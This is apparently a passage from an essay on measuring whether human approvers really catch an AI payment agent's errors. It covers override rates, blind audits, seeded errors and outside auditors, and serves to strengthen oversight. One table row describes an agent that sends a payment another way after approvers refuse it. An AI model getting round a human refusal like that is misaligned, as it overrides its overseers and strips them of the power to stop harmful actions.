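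Managers and regulators often look at the override rate, the share of the system's proposed actions that people refuse or change. A low rate alone doesn't show whether people are catching the bad actions. Suppose two approvers each review 1,000 payments, ten of them bad, and each refuses ten, an override rate of 1%. One refuses nine bad payments and one good one, while the other refuses one bad payment and nine good ones. If the system then improves until only one payment in a thousand is bad, a perfect approver's rate falls to 0.1%, the same as that of an approver who has stopped reading and refuses one payment in a thousand at random. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the system proposes many bad actions or that the approver is careful or irritable.

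To interpret the rate, the company has to check whether the overrides were right. A second person should judge a random mixture of refused and released payments without knowing what the first approver decided. The released payments matter most because they include any bad ones the approver missed. The company should also define a bad payment before anyone starts judging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result was subjective and shifted while they were checking an agent's work, and an auditor who knows how a payment turned out may be tempted to change the definition.

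It is also useful to collect approvers' reasons. If half of the refusals cite a missing purchase order, the problem is in the purchasing system and approvers are wasting their time on it. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may let an output they believe is wrong stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it. In the payments example, refusing a payment would take a paragraph, while releasing it would take one click. The company can even this out by asking for an equally short reason for both decisions, or by also asking for reasons for a random selection of releases.

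These measurements describe the approvers, but customers care about the money. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective human oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The company can estimate that impact by comparing the payments the approvers stopped with those an automatic check alone would have stopped from the same set. If the difference is close to zero, the approvers add little except delay.

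### Finding out why a team fails

A failed test rarely shows what is wrong. Sterz and colleagues offer a useful way to look for the cause. They argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For the payments team, each missing condition would likely show up differently in the test results and need a different repair.

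| Condition | Sign that it is missing | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Approvers refuse a payment and the agent sends it another way | Block every route at the bank account, not in the agent's instructions |
| Knowledge | Approvers catch duplicates but miss changed bank details | Show the date and source of each change beside the invoice |
| Self-control | Misses cluster late in the shift | Shorter turns, breaks and some more varied work |
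| Fitting intentions | Misses rise when the team is behind on its payment targets | Stop judging approvers by how quickly invoices get paid |

"Self-control" here includes the ability to stay focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Telling that person to concentrate is unlikely to help for long. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends changing the job to offer stimulating tasks, some autonomy and a role that people can identify with. Seeded errors may help a little because they give the approver something to find.

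Changing the order in which a reviewer sees information can fix poor knowledge. A reviewer who sees the agent's recommendation first tends to notice evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues discuss showing reviewers the system's output only after they have reached their own decision. That would take too long for 200 payments a day, but may be worth doing for the ten largest.

The four conditions are less useful for deciding whether oversight passes a test. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power and knowledge a person needs, because that varies with the setting, and they don't try to settle how much effectiveness is enough. A contract term requiring "sufficient knowledge" would be as hard to enforce as one requiring "appropriate judgment". The conditions are most useful when the company has already measured that its approvers miss 30% of errors and wants to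 know why.

### Letting outsiders check the result

A company that writes, runs and marks its own test will be tempted to make it easy. It can plant only large errors, drop an embarrassing drill as "unrepresentative", or repeat the test until the team passes. The simplest protection is to give the test plan to an outside auditor before planting the first error. The plan should fix the number and kinds of errors, the dates and the pass mark, and the auditor should receive every result, including those of abandoned tests.

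Organisations often object that publishing a test would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep secret the seeded errors and the exact amount that triggers a review, but not to withhold the number of errors planted, the number missed, the false-alarm rate and the slowest stop, which would be of little help to a thief planning a particular theft.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for weapons. An enemy who knew that crews miss a certain kind of decoy would use that decoy, so the public may never see detailed results, though people with security clearances can. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Ordinary citizens still could not verify a claim about human judgment, but a senator who had read that crews caught 31 of 59 planted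 errors would be unlikely to accept an assurance that humans make the decisions as enough.

### What still needs judgment

The procedure turns one large judgment into several smaller ones that other people can see and dispute. Somebody still has to decide which actions deserve a review. For example, a missed payment of $4,000 is trivial to a large company but may be a month's income to the supplier.

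Someone also has to choose the acceptable miss rate. A result of 59 catches out of 59 supports a rate below 5%, but it doesn't establish whether 5% is good enough. That rate may be acceptable for invoices but indefensible for a weapon that might mistake an ambulance for a truck. The people who would bear the harm should have a say in the number, but they are seldom present when a company or ministry chooses it.

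Choosing realistic errors also takes expertise. Agents can fail in ways nobody has thought of, so testers can't plant every kind of mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to be flexible, so no one can list all their sequences of actions in advance, and that testing many-step behaviour costs much more than testing single answers. A good score on forged invoices is weak evidence that approvers would notice an agent paying every supplier a year early. The company can add each new kind of failure to the test after it happens, but until then it depends on an approver noticing something odd and having time to ask about it.

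A test also can't take its numbers from other research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that studies of oversight either stay conceptual or mostly use artificial checking tasks with indirect measures of success. Their results are useful warnings about what to look for, but a company that wants to know how well its approvers check invoices at the end of a long month has to test them on its own invoices under those conditions.
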